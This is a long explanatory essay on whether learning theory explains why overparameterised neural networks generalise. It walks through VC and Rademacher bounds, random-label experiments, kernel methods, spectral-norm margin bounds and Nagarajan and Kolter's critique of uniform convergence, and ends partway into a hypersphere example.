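# Can Learning Theory Explain Why Overparameterised Neural Networks Generalise?

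## What would count as explaining why a trained network generalises?

In supervised learning, a program receives examples with their correct answers and produces a rule for answering new cases. The examples might be photographs, labelled with the object each one shows, or records of last year's students, labelled with whether each one passed the exam. A neural network is one kind of rule. It runs the input through layers of simple arithmetic set by numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights start at random values, and training changes them in small steps, usually by gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error on the examples.

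A network generalises when it also predicts well on examples not used in its training. Networks with far more weights than training examples routinely do this, although statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a rule chosen from a finite sample performs on new cases, gave little reason to expect it. Many papers have since claimed to explain why, but they do not all mean the same thing by "explain".

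### Training error, population error and the gap

Seldin (2025) sets out the usual starting point in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. The training set consists of n pairs of an input and its correct label, each drawn independently from the same unknown probability distribution. The learner then picks a function h from a hypothesis class H, the set of all functions it could output. For a network of a given design, H contains every function that some setting of the weights produces.

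The training error of h is the fraction of the training examples that it gets wrong, and its population error is the probability that it is wrong on a fresh example from the same distribution. The generalisation gap is the population error minus the training error. We can compute the training error but not the population error, because the distribution is unknown. Learning theory is therefore about inferring the population error from the training error.

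The words "from the same distribution" matter because, as Seldin warns, the standard results are valid only if the training examples are independent and the new cases come from the same source. A language model that learned from *The Wall Street Journal* may do badly on Twitter, and no theorem about the generalisation gap rules this out. The question here is why networks predict well on fresh data of the kind they trained on, not why they cope or fail when conditions change. Even this question involves an idealisation. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, told Communications of the ACM that real-world datasets are not samples from one fixed population. Benchmarks come closer to this ideal than most datasets, because their makers usually split one collection of data into training and test parts.

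A function can have low training error and still be wrong on new inputs. The nearest-neighbour rule, for example, gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Its training error is always zero, whatever the labels are, because the closest example to any training input is that input itself. How well it does on new inputs depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one function to another when both fit the data. Its bias is the assumption that nearby inputs share a label, which is reasonable if the inputs are homework grades and the label is whether the student passed.

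Seldin also gives a case where no bias of this kind could help. A learner must predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the learner sees a sample of n, and its hypothesis class contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers. Some assignment fits the sample perfectly, so the learner's training error is 0. But it can only guess for the students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the total, so its expected population error is at least 1/4.

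### Counting the functions a learner could choose

Start with a single function that somebody wrote down before seeing any data. Each training example is then like the toss of a biased coin that lands "wrong" with probability equal to the function's population error, and the training error is the observed fraction of "wrong" tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far the two can drift apart:

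P( |population error − training error| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With 50,000 examples, there is at least a 95% chance that the two errors differ by no more than about 0.6 of a percentage point. This guarantee does not apply to a trained network, because the training procedure chose the network for doing well on those same examples. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) notes that the inequality for a fixed function does not automatically carry over when the same sample is used to fit and evaluate the classifier.

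Seldin compares the problem to choosing an archer for a competition by letting every candidate shoot once. A poor archer occasionally hits the bullseye, so if there are enough poor archers, one almost certainly will, and the selector will send that one to the competition.

The standard repair is to ask for a guarantee that covers all the candidates at once, so that it holds no matter which of them training selects. The name for this property is uniform convergence. For a finite class the argument takes two lines, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives it in full. Call it a bad event for a function when its training and population errors differ by ε or more. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of each bad event to 2 exp(−2nε²). The union bound, which is the fact that the probability of at least one of several events cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities,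 then limits the probability of any bad event anywhere in the class to 2|H| exp(−2nε²), where |H| is the number of functions in it. Set this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

gap ≤ √[ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ]

The guarantee depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so it loosens slowly as the class grows. With 50,000 examples, allowing a million functions loosens it from 0.6 to about 1.3 percentage points.

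The result is very different for neural networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several image classifiers, including a small version of a design called Inception with 1,649,402 weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 training images in ten categories. At 32 bits per weight, the network has 2 to the power of about 53 million possible settings, so ln|H| can be as large as 36.6 million. Dividing by 2n, or 100,000, gives 366, whose square root is about 19.

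So the theorem guarantees that the gap is at most 19, but the gap can never exceed 1 anyway. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because it is no better than what holds trivially. Choosing δ = 0.05 adds only 3.7 to the 36.6 million, and cutting the precision of every weight from 32 bits to 8 only halves the bound, which leaves it well above 1.

The formula guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 from 50,000 examples only if ln|H| + ln(2/δ) is no more than 1,000. About 1,400 bits must therefore be enough to specify any network in H, far fewer than the 53 million bits in the full set of weights. At full precision, 1,400 bits specify about 45 weights. Spread over the whole network, they provide less than one bit per thousand weights. Guaranteeing the same gap with all 53 million bits would take around 1.8 billion training images.

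The bound is somewhat tighter for a network that fits its training set exactly. A function with population error above ε has probability at most exp(−εn) of making no mistakes on n independent examples. A union bound over the class then limits the population error to (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n, without the square root. Zhao proves this for the realisable case, in which some function in the class describes the data correctly. For an error of 0.1, the bound now allows about 7,200 bits, which is still four orders of magnitude too few.

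None of this predicts that the network will fail. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, stress that theorems of this type have the form "if the class is small, the gap is small", and that nothing follows from them when the class is large. The Inception network got about 86% of the test images right without any of the usual aids to generalisation, so its gap was about 0.14. The bound of 19 is true, but it does not explain why the gap was 0.14.

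One possible response is to divide the tolerated failure probability δ unequally among the functions. The derivation above gives every function an equal share, but a prior weighting fixed before seeing the data can give some functions a larger share and therefore tighter guarantees.

### Infinite classes: VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Mathematicians usually treat weights as real numbers, which makes |H| infinite and the finite-class formula useless even in principle. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis got round this by counting labellings instead of functions. A class of yes-or-no classifiers can label any finite set of points in only finitely many ways, however many functions it contains.

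A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible pattern of labels on them. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, some classifiers draw a straight line across the plane and label one side "yes" and the other "no". The class of all such classifiers shatters the three corners of a triangle, since a line can separate any subset of the corners from the rest. It cannot shatter the four corners of a square, because no line separates one diagonal pair from the other, and it cannot shatter any other set of four points either. Its VC dimension is therefore 3.

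The VC dimension is useful because of the Sauer–Shelah lemma. Once the sample is larger than the VC dimension, the number of patterns stops doubling with each new point and grows only polynomially. Lines can produce at most 166,751 patterns on 100 points in the plane, out of roughly 10³⁰ possible patterns. To bound the gap, the proof compares the training set with a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Functions that agree on all 2n points are interchangeable in this comparison, so the union bound only has to cover the patterns on those points, and the result no longer depends on the infinite |H|.

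VC dimension can differ greatly from the number of parameters. In Zhao's example, classifiers that output the sign of sin(ax) have one adjustable parameter, a, but infinite VC dimension, because a sine wave of high enough frequency can match any labels on suitably placed points. For networks, though, the two are close. Zhao shows that when every unit outputs only a sign, a network with p weights has VC dimension of order p log p at most. The resulting guarantee is informative only when there are at least about as many examples as weights, and the Inception network had 33 weights for each image.

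Rademacher complexity measures the same kind of flexibility on the inputs actually at hand. Toss a fair coin for each of the n training inputs to give it a label of +1 or −1. Find the function in the class that agrees best with the tosses, and record its correlation with them, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement on exactly half. The average over all possible tosses is the empirical Rademacher complexity:

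R(H) = E_σ [ sup over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

where the σᵢ are the coin tosses and the h(xᵢ) are the function's answers. Suppose the class has only two members, "always +1" and "always −1". On two inputs the tosses agree with each other half the time, in which case one of the two functions matches them perfectly; otherwise both score zero. The complexity is 1/2. On 100 inputs the same class manages only about 0.08, since long runs of tosses rarely lean far to one side. A class that can produce every labelling scores 1 however many inputs there are.

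Kawaguchi and colleagues cite the corresponding guarantee, under which the gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the class's losses (averaged over training sets) plus √[ln(1/δ)/(2n)]. This bound is sharper than VC theory's because it uses real inputs rather than the worst possible arrangement of points. But the coin tosses replace the real labels, so the calculation leaves out any relationship between the inputs and their real labels. Zhang and colleagues' networks easily fitted random labels, so their complexity is near its maximum.

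### A guarantee, a certificate and a prediction

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, asked what it means to explain generalisation in deep learning. Making it possible for people to follow how a network gets from input to output does not explain why it generalises. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) separates these two questions. A network might generalise well or badly whether or not people can follow how it works.

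Much of classical theory seeks a guarantee that can be computed before training from the network's design and the number of examples. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines a generalisation bound as one that holds for every distribution, sample size and confidence level. The finite-class and VC bounds both meet this definition. If such a bound were small for a real network, it would explain a great deal, because it would show that no network of that design could fit 50,000 examples and then do much worse on new ones. But a small bound is hard to obtain because it must hold for every distribution, covering birthdays and ID numbers as well as photographs of cats. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) called a tight guarantee in problems of practical interest the ultimate goal of the theory, and judged it out of reach.

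A certificate computed after training requires much less, because it covers only one trained network or a short list of them. The simplest way to get one is to test on examples that the training procedure never touched. Kawaguchi and colleagues work out a case with 10,000 held-out examples and up to a billion candidate networks. With probability 90%, the population error of every candidate exceeds its held-out error by at most 6.94 percentage points. The finite-class formula, which gave 19 earlier, gives a tighter bound here of about 3.4 points. The networks are the same as before, but the bound is smaller because picking one of a billion candidates takes only 30 bits, and the held-out examples had no influence on the millions of weights inside each candidate.

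Few methods give better assurance that a network generalises than testing it on held-out data, but the result explains almost nothing about why it does. Dziugaite and colleagues call the held-out estimate "essentially silent" as a theory, and they are right, because the estimate would be the same if the network had succeeded for an entirely different reason. Certificates that use only the training data and the final weights can explain more, provided that the property they measure is a plausible cause of the success.

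Scientists in other fields would call a quantitative prediction of the test error an explanation if it came with a mechanism that produces that error. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue for a theory of this sort, modelled on physics, and prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous bounds on the worst case. Such a theory should give the test error as a function of, say, the size of the training set, and an experiment should be able to prove it wrong. But a prediction that is right on average guarantees nothing about a particular network, and anybody who has to approve one for deployment would be better served by testing it on 10,000 held-out examples.

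Dziugaite and colleagues place a satisfactory theory somewhere between VC bounds and a held-out test. It must use some facts about the data or the training algorithm, but it should not need every detail of both. They also want it to predict whether generalisation improves or worsens when an experimenter changes the width or depth of the network or the amount of data. Besides being too large, VC bounds fail this requirement because they loosen as a network grows wider, while *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* points out that wider networks often generalise better in practice.

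Dziugaite and colleagues use support vector machines to illustrate why an explanation of generalisation needs a mechanism. These are linear classifiers that separate two groups of points with the widest possible margin. When examples far outnumber input dimensions, VC theory explains their success and the margin is irrelevant. In the opposite case VC theory cannot explain it, but a wide margin still can. One can also prove a bound on the population error from the length of the learned weight vector, and this bound may track the error closely across many experiments. But the length is not what makes the classifier accurate, since doubling every entry of the weight vector after training doubles the bound without changing any prediction.

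## What did training on random labels show?

The bound of 19 for the small Inception network came from a crude count of every possible setting of its weights. Training might reach only a tiny fraction of those settings, and a bound that counted only the reachable functions might be small enough to be useful. Zhang and colleagues tested this possibility with an experiment modelled on the randomisation tests used in statistics. They trained a network on real data, then trained the same network in the same way on a copy of the data whose true labels had been replaced with random ones. Nobody can learn to predict random labels, so an argument for expecting a small generalisation gap must be unsound if it applies equally to both runs.

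*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* traces the puzzle to earlier work by Bartlett in 1996 and by Neyshabur and colleagues in 2014, and credits Zhang and colleagues with sharpening it. Their result prompted many attempts to explain generalisation, and in 2021 they republished their paper with a survey of this later work.

### Networks can fit pure noise

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained the small Inception network, a small AlexNet (an older image classifier), and two plain networks, one with a single hidden layer of 512 units and one with three such layers. They also trained a full-size Inception network on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 categories.

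In the main experiment, every training image received a random label, which stayed fixed throughout training. In other versions, the labels were left alone and the images were changed. Their pixels were shuffled, either in the same way for every image or differently for each, or the images were replaced with random noise of the same mean and variance. The networks could still fit the training set.

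The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent for networks trained without randomly cropped images. With true labels and no weight decay (a penalty on large weights), all four networks reached 100% on the training set.

| Network | Test, true labels | Test, true labels, weight decay | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75 | 86.03 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
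| Small AlexNet | 76.07 | 77.36 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 52.39 | 53.35 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 50.51 | 50.39 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The networks trained on random labels did no better on the test images than guessing, which gets 10% right. Changing only the labels raised Inception's generalisation gap from 0.14 to 0.90. The experimenters did not adjust the learning rate or any other setting, and training took only a few times longer. On ImageNet, again without any tuning, the network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

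Networks fitted labels to noise images sooner than they fitted random labels to real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes arbitrary labels easier to fit.

In intermediate experiments, each label had some fixed probability of being random. The networks always fitted the whole training set, and their test error rose steadily towards 90% as the proportion of random labels grew. A network can therefore learn the real pattern in some of its labels while fitting the noise in the rest.

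### Why this empties bounds that ignore the labels

A bound computed only from the network's design, the training procedure and the number of examples is the same for both runs, because all three are the same. It must be at least 0.90 to hold for the random labels, so it cannot explain why the gap on the real labels is 0.14.

Rademacher complexity fails for this reason. A class that can fit any labels contains a function that gets an image wrong exactly when that image's coin toss came up +1. On average that is half the images, so with a loss of 1 for each mistake the complexity of the losses is 1/2, and the guarantee allows a gap of more than 1. Zhang and colleagues tried only a few of the possible labellings, but the complexity is an average over random tosses, so the argument only requires that networks can fit typical labellings.

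A more careful count of the functions in the class might bring the bound of 19 down a long way, but never to a useful value. There are 10 to the power of 50,000 ways to label the CIFAR-10 training set, and a class that can fit them all must contain at least that many functions. Its ln|H| is therefore at least 115,129, and the finite-class formula gives a bound of at least 1.07, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

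Counting only the functions that training can reach does not help either. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) defines the effective capacity of a training procedure as the set of functions the procedure can reach on some dataset. This set includes the networks that memorised random labels, because the dataset can be one with random labels.

Uniform stability, another classical tool, measures how much a learner's predictions can change when one training example changes. It takes the worst case over datasets, so it does not depend on the actual labels. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier used it to bound the generalisation gap for networks trained with few steps of gradient descent.

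Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d input numbers each. The first d weights combine each input into a single number, chosen so that no two examples get the same one. Each example has a hidden unit that outputs zero until just below that example's number and rises steadily after it. The example with the smallest number activates only its own unit, so the weight on that unit's output can be set to produce the right label. The next example activates two units, and the second output weight corrects whatever error the first leaves. Repeating this correction for the remaining examples, in increasing order of their numbers, fits every label. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, the construction takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in any network in the table.

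### Regularisation is not the main cause

The textbook remedy for an overly rich class is regularisation, which restrains the learner during training so that it stays within a simpler part of the class. Besides weight decay, common methods include dropout, which switches off random units during training, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. If these methods were the main reason that networks generalise, then networks trained without them should generalise badly.

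Networks trained without regularisation do somewhat worse on test data. Removing random cropping and weight decay lowered Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, removing all regularisation caused a much larger drop, from 77.84% to 59.80%, though this was still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. With data augmentation alone, accuracy was 72.95%.

Regularised networks could usually fit random labels as well. Inception still reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, and 91.18% on ImageNet with weight decay and dropout. AlexNet with weight decay, however, failed to converge on random labels. Arpit and colleagues later found that dropout in particular could limit how well networks fit random labels without reducing their accuracy on real data. So regularisation can hinder memorisation, but it cannot be the main cause of generalisation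 in networks that generalise without it.

The choice of network made much more difference to test accuracy. Without regularisation, Inception and the network with three hidden layers both fit their training sets perfectly, whether the labels were true or random. When trained on the true labels, however, Inception classified 86% of the test images correctly, compared with 52% for the other network. Because both networks can fit random labels, a good explanation has to account for this difference in some other way.

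### Networks learn patterns before exceptions

A network that could store 50,000 arbitrary labels might still recognise cats by what they have in common, so the random-label results don't show that networks simply memorise real data. To look for signs that networks learn such common features, Arpit and colleagues compared training on real data with training on noise, using CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits.

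Researchers trained a network 100 times from different random starting weights, stopping after one pass through the data, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples consistently right and others consistently wrong, as one would expect if the easy examples fit patterns that the network learns early. With noise images, error rates varied between examples no more than they would by chance.

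In another experiment they replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. During this later stage, the fraction of images for which a tiny change to the pixels could alter the network's answer rose sharply. The network had evidently learned a fairly simple rule first and then complicated it to fit the noise.

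Training time supports the same conclusion. Adding examples lengthened training much more for noise than for real data. A network can use what it learned from earlier photographs of cats when it learns a new one, but it has to learn each new random example from scratch.

Although networks learn patterns first, they also memorise some images. Inception gets every training image right but only 86% of new ones. If the experimenters had left any one image out of the training set, the network would have had roughly a 14% chance of getting it wrong. So it gets about one training image in seven right only because it saw that image with its label.

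These experiments also show the order in which networks learn things but don't explain it. Arpit and colleagues say it remains unclear why networks that can fit noise find solutions that generalise on real data. They recommend looking for a measure of capacity that depends on the data.

### Kernel methods do the same

A kernel method predicts by weighting training examples according to their similarity to the new input. It has no deep layers, and one can fit it exactly to the training set by solving a system of linear equations. Zhang and colleagues did this on MNIST, without regularisation, and got a test error of 1.2%.

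Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, showed that this result was consistent across six real and two synthetic datasets. Kernel methods that fitted the training data exactly, or nearly so, had the best test error or close to it, and stopping the training early helped little or not at all. A model therefore does not need a deep architecture to fit all its training data and still generalise.

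Belkin and colleagues then added label noise. When 80% of the MNIST labels are random, even the best possible classifier is wrong on about 72% of similarly corrupted test labels, since a random label is still correct one time in ten. Kernel methods that fitted all the noise had test errors close to this minimum. Their training error was zero, so their generalisation gap was at least 0.72. Random guessing would have a test error of 0.90, so a useful bound on the gap would have to fall between 0.72 and 0.90, and the researchers knew of none precise enough.

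They also compared two measures of similarity: the Gaussian kernel, which varies smoothly with distance, and the Laplacian kernel, which has a sharp peak. The table shows how many passes through the data each kernel needed to fit the training labels.

| Dataset | Laplacian, true labels | Laplacian, random | Gaussian, true labels | Gaussian, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 4 | 7 | 20 | 873 |
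| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 21 | 46 | 1,066 |
| TIMIT (speech) | 3 | 4 | 7 | 22 |

On MNIST, the Gaussian kernel took 44 times as long to fit random labels as true ones, while the Laplacian kernel took less than twice as long. The two kernels had very similar test errors, so how quickly a method can fit noise is evidently a poor guide to how well it generalises.

Belkin and colleagues' main theorem gives a lower bound on the norm of the fitted function, which roughly measures how large and jagged it is. If the labels contain noise, any function that uses a Gaussian kernel to fit them by a clear margin has a norm of at least A·exp(B·n^(1/d)), where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of input dimensions, and A and B are constants. Most generalisation bounds for kernel methods grow with a power of the norm, so they become useless as n increases. However, the theorem is weaker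 than it looks for images. MNIST has 784 dimensions, so going from 600 to 60,000 examples raises n^(1/d) only from 1.008 to 1.014. Their measurements are more persuasive. On a synthetic dataset with 50 dimensions, making 1% of the labels random increased the norm more than tenfold, while the test error stayed at about 1%, the lowest possible.

### How much did the paper overturn?

A researcher writing as LawrenceC looked back on the episode in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. LawrenceC uses "theory" to mean the attempt to explain networks with bounds from statistical learning theory, and admits that the title exaggerates. In early 2016, researchers were cautiously optimistic that somebody would find the sense in which trained networks are simple. LawrenceC argues that the random-label result ended that optimism, at least for measures of complexity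 that ignore the data.

A reader asked what results would have vindicated VC dimension. LawrenceC replied that random labels might have taken 100 times as many training steps, or the networks might have failed to fit them at all. Training on random labels actually took between 1.5 and 3.5 times as long. The first test looks doubtful, because with the Gaussian kernel a large slowdown on random labels did not come with better generalisation.

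Dmitry Vaintrob objected in the comments that the post treated several kinds of theory as one. He agreed that VC dimension is largely defunct, but did not see why that mattered so much, since newer theories of very wide networks use other notions of generalisation and can reproduce how networks generalise on MNIST. LawrenceC came to agree in part, and within days published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, which calls some of the work on infinitely wide and deep networks much more interesting than expected.

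Another commenter on *The paper that killed deep learning theory* questioned whether the result had refuted even statistical learning theory. A standard textbook from 2014 already covered PAC-Bayes bounds and nonuniform learning, which divides a rich class of functions into simpler subclasses and gives tighter guarantees for some than for others. A network that fits real labels might belong to a simpler subclass than one that fits random labels. Theorists could then conclude that they only had to find the right measure of complexity. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson has since argued that the result required no rethinking.

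The commenter is right that the experiment rules out only bounds that give the same value for real and random labels, and these methods can give different values. Their formulas have a place for a measure of complexity, but in 2016 nobody had shown a measure that was small for real networks like Inception.

The obvious candidate was the size of the trained weights. Contrary to LawrenceC's view, the regularisation experiments do not also rule this out, because gradient descent might keep the weights small without an explicit penalty. In one discouraging case, Zhang and colleagues found that preprocessing the MNIST images raised the norm of their kernel solution from about 220 to 390 while halving its test error. But the two norms belong to different representations of the images, so the comparison does not settle whether a bound that also accounts for the representation could work.

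## Why did bounds based on the trained weights fail?

From 2017, theorists looked for a measure of weight size that would be smaller for a network trained on real labels than for the same network trained on random ones. The bounds they proved distinguished the two cases, but some got worse as the training set grew.

### Margins and spectral norms

In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) proved a bound that depends on how decisively a network classifies its training examples. An image classifier has one output for each category, and its answer is the category with the largest output. Its margin on an example is the output for the correct category minus the largest of the other outputs. A large margin means the outputs would have to change a lot to change the answer.

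Raw margins reveal little, because doubling the weights in the last layer doubles every margin without changing any answer. When Bartlett and colleagues trained an AlexNet on CIFAR-10, its raw margins were similar for true and random labels. They therefore compared the margins with a quantity R, the spectral complexity, which measures how strongly the network can magnify differences between inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network of a given design and every margin γ satisfy

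population error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖ R ln W / (γn) + √[ln(1/δ)/n] )

where

R = [ Π ρᵢ‖Aᵢ‖ ] × [ Σ (dᵢ/‖Aᵢ‖)^(2/3) ]^(3/2)

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the n training inputs. If every input has length B, then ‖X‖ is B√n, and the main term shrinks like 1/√n as long as R/γ stays the same. W is the width of the widest layer, and it affects the bound only through its logarithm.

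The first bracket in R is a product over the layers. Aᵢ is the matrix of weights in layer i, and ‖Aᵢ‖ is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. ρᵢ is the steepest slope of the nonlinear function that follows the layer. It is 1 for the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The product limits how much a small change in the input can change the output.

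The second bracket sums over the layers and measures how far the weights are from reference values fixed in advance, such as zero. For layer i, dᵢ is the sum of the distances between each unit's incoming weights and their reference values. With zero as the reference, doubling the last layer's weights doubles both R and the margins, so R/γ does not change. This removes the flaw in bounds that use only the length of the weight vector.

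The proof replaces the infinite class of networks with a finite list of representatives, chosen so that every network gives nearly the same outputs as one of them on the training inputs. Rounding the weights in one layer causes a small error, which the later layers can magnify by at most the product of their spectral norms. If R is small and the margins are large, even coarse rounding is accurate enough, so a short list is enough.

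The experiments were encouraging. On CIFAR-10, the product of spectral norms closely followed the generalisation gap during training, for both true and random labels, while the ordinary length of the weight vector did not. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed the growth. The rescaled margins were also clearly larger for true labels than for random ones, and larger for the easy MNIST digits than for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has similar images in 100 categories, they were about as small as on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Test error on CIFAR-100 was indeed large, but a network can still learn to predict its labels on new images, which is impossible when the labels are random.

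These comparisons concern the bound's relative size, not its numerical value. R multiplies the spectral norms together, so it can grow exponentially with depth. Five layers with a norm of 3 give a product of 243, and ten give 59,049. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues derived a similar bound by a different method in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017), but Bartlett and colleagues showed that it is never tighter than their own. They also left open why gradient descent should find networks with large margins.

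### More data made the bounds worse

A bound that is too large by a constant factor might still explain how generalisation depends on the amount of data. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) checked whether the new bounds shrink as the training set grows. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, updating the weights after each example, and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Using the same stopping rule for every training set made the margins comparable.

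Test error fell roughly as n^−0.43, where n is the number of training examples. But the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n. As a result, both spectral-norm bounds grew roughly as n^0.68. At these rates, training on 16 times as much data cuts test error by about 70% but makes the bounds 6.6 times larger.

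The bounds contain a factor of 1/√n, so the norms in them must have grown as about n^1.18 to produce this result. Older bounds based on counting parameters shrink like 1/√n because the number of parameters stays the same as n increases. When theorists replaced the parameter count with norms, they unintentionally introduced quantities that grow with the size of the training set.

The problem was less severe in some other settings. The table shows how the bounds and the test error changed with n.

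| Network and training | Bounds | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, 1 example per update | n^0.68 | n^−0.43 |
| Five layers, 32 examples per update | n^−0.23 | n^−0.44 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^−0.066 | n^−0.35 |

So these bounds grow with more data for deep networks trained with very small batches, but not for all networks. In the other two cases the bounds shrank, but much too slowly. With 16,384 training examples, reducing the batch size raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, even though it slightly lowered the test error.

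Nagarajan and Kolter found that the bounds still grew as n^0.48 when they set γ to the median margin, even though this lets half the training examples fall short of γ. Measuring distances from the centre of the region that training explores would not help either, because networks trained from the same starting weights on different samples also ended up further apart as n grew. Even networks trained on the same examples in a different order ended up further apart when the training set was larger. Much of the growth in the norms therefore seems to come from chance details of training that have little effect on the network's answers.

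### A linear classifier that defeats uniform convergence

A better norm might not depend on these accidents. Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether any such improvement could work by constructing a problem in which a simple classifier generalises almost perfectly but every two-sided uniform convergence bound is nearly vacuous. A two-sided bound limits the difference between training and population error in both directions.

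In a version with convenient numbers, there are n = 100 training examples in two equally likely classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is y times a fixed vector s with squared length 0.005. The noise part consists of D = 10,000 numbers drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/D, so its squared length is about 1, or 200 times that of the signal.

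The classifier is linear and its weights start at zero. For each training example, a gradient step adds the label y times the input to the weights. The signal parts all point in the same direction, so the signal weights become 100 times the signal vector s. The noise weights become a sum of 100 unrelated random vectors.

This classifier's margin on an example is y times its output. The signal contributes 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 to every margin, but the noise's contribution depends on the example. In the table, ± marks one standard deviation.

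| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh example | 0.5 | 0 ± 0.1 | 0.5 ± 0.1 |
| Training example | 0.5 | 1 ± 0.1 | 1.5 ± 0.1 |
| Training example, noise reversed | 0.5 | −1 ± 0.1 | −0.5 ± 0.1 |

The noise in a fresh example is unrelated to each of the 100 vectors in the noise weights. Each vector contributes about 0.01 with a random sign, so most of the contributions cancel and the total is about 0.1 in size. But the noise in a training example is itself one of the 100 vectors, and that vector contributes its squared length, 1. Reversing the sign of the example's noise changes this contribution to −1.

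The classifier gets every training example right, and it gets a fresh example wrong only if the noise falls more than five standard deviations below its mean, which happens about three times in ten million. Yet it gets all 100 training examples wrong when their noise is reversed.

A two-sided uniform convergence bound must cover every classifier that training might produce, paired with every training set that might occur. Nagarajan and Kolter relax this requirement as far as possible by letting the theorist discard any collection of training sets with total probability up to δ and consider only the classifiers trained on the remaining sets.

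Discarding bad training sets does not help, because Gaussian noise is symmetric, which makes a training set exactly as likely as its reversed version. If δ is 0.05, both versions remain at least 90% of the time. The classifier trained on one version has a population error near 0 but an error of 1 on the other version, so the bound must be at least 1 minus a tiny amount. A theorist could discard the bad set for one classifier, but each classifier has a different bad set, and discarding them all would exceed the allowed probability δ.

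In the actual theorem, the signal contributes 4 to each margin and a training example's own noise contributes about 32, so the margins are about 36 on the training set and −28 on its reversed version. With 100 examples and 10,000 noise dimensions, a fresh example would have a margin of 4 ± 3.2, and the classifier would get about one in ten wrong. The proof therefore requires many more dimensions, about 1.2 million for an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The version above needs fewer because its noise contributes only twice as much as its signal, instead of eight times, and because the theorem's proof uses conservative constants.

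The example also suggests why norms grew on MNIST. Each new training example adds its own noise to the weights, so the length of the weight vector grows like √n. A standard norm bound for linear classifiers is on the order of this length divided by the product of the margin and √n, so the growth cancels the benefit of more data. Here that ratio is 12.2/(1.5 × 10), or about 0.8, even though the classifier is almost never wrong.

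The construction differs from real learning in that more data can make the classifier worse. With 1,000 examples and the signal's contribution still at 0.5, the noise on a fresh example grows to ± 0.32, and the error rises to about 6%. Nagarajan and Kolter call this an artefact of the setup, in which the learner finds the signal direction exactly. If the learner had to estimate the direction, more data would improve the estimate, and with enough noise dimensions this improvement would outweigh the extra noise.

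The result does not contradict the classical theorem that a class of classifiers is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* explains that learnability requires success on every distribution, while the puzzle about neural networks concerns one algorithm on particular distributions.

### Two hyperspheres

Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the same effect in a neural network, using a problem with no separate noise dimensions. The inputs were points in 1,000 dimensions, spread evenly over two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.1. The network had to decide which sphere each point was on. It had one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units and was trained on between 4,096 and 65,536 points by ordinary gradient descent in small batches.

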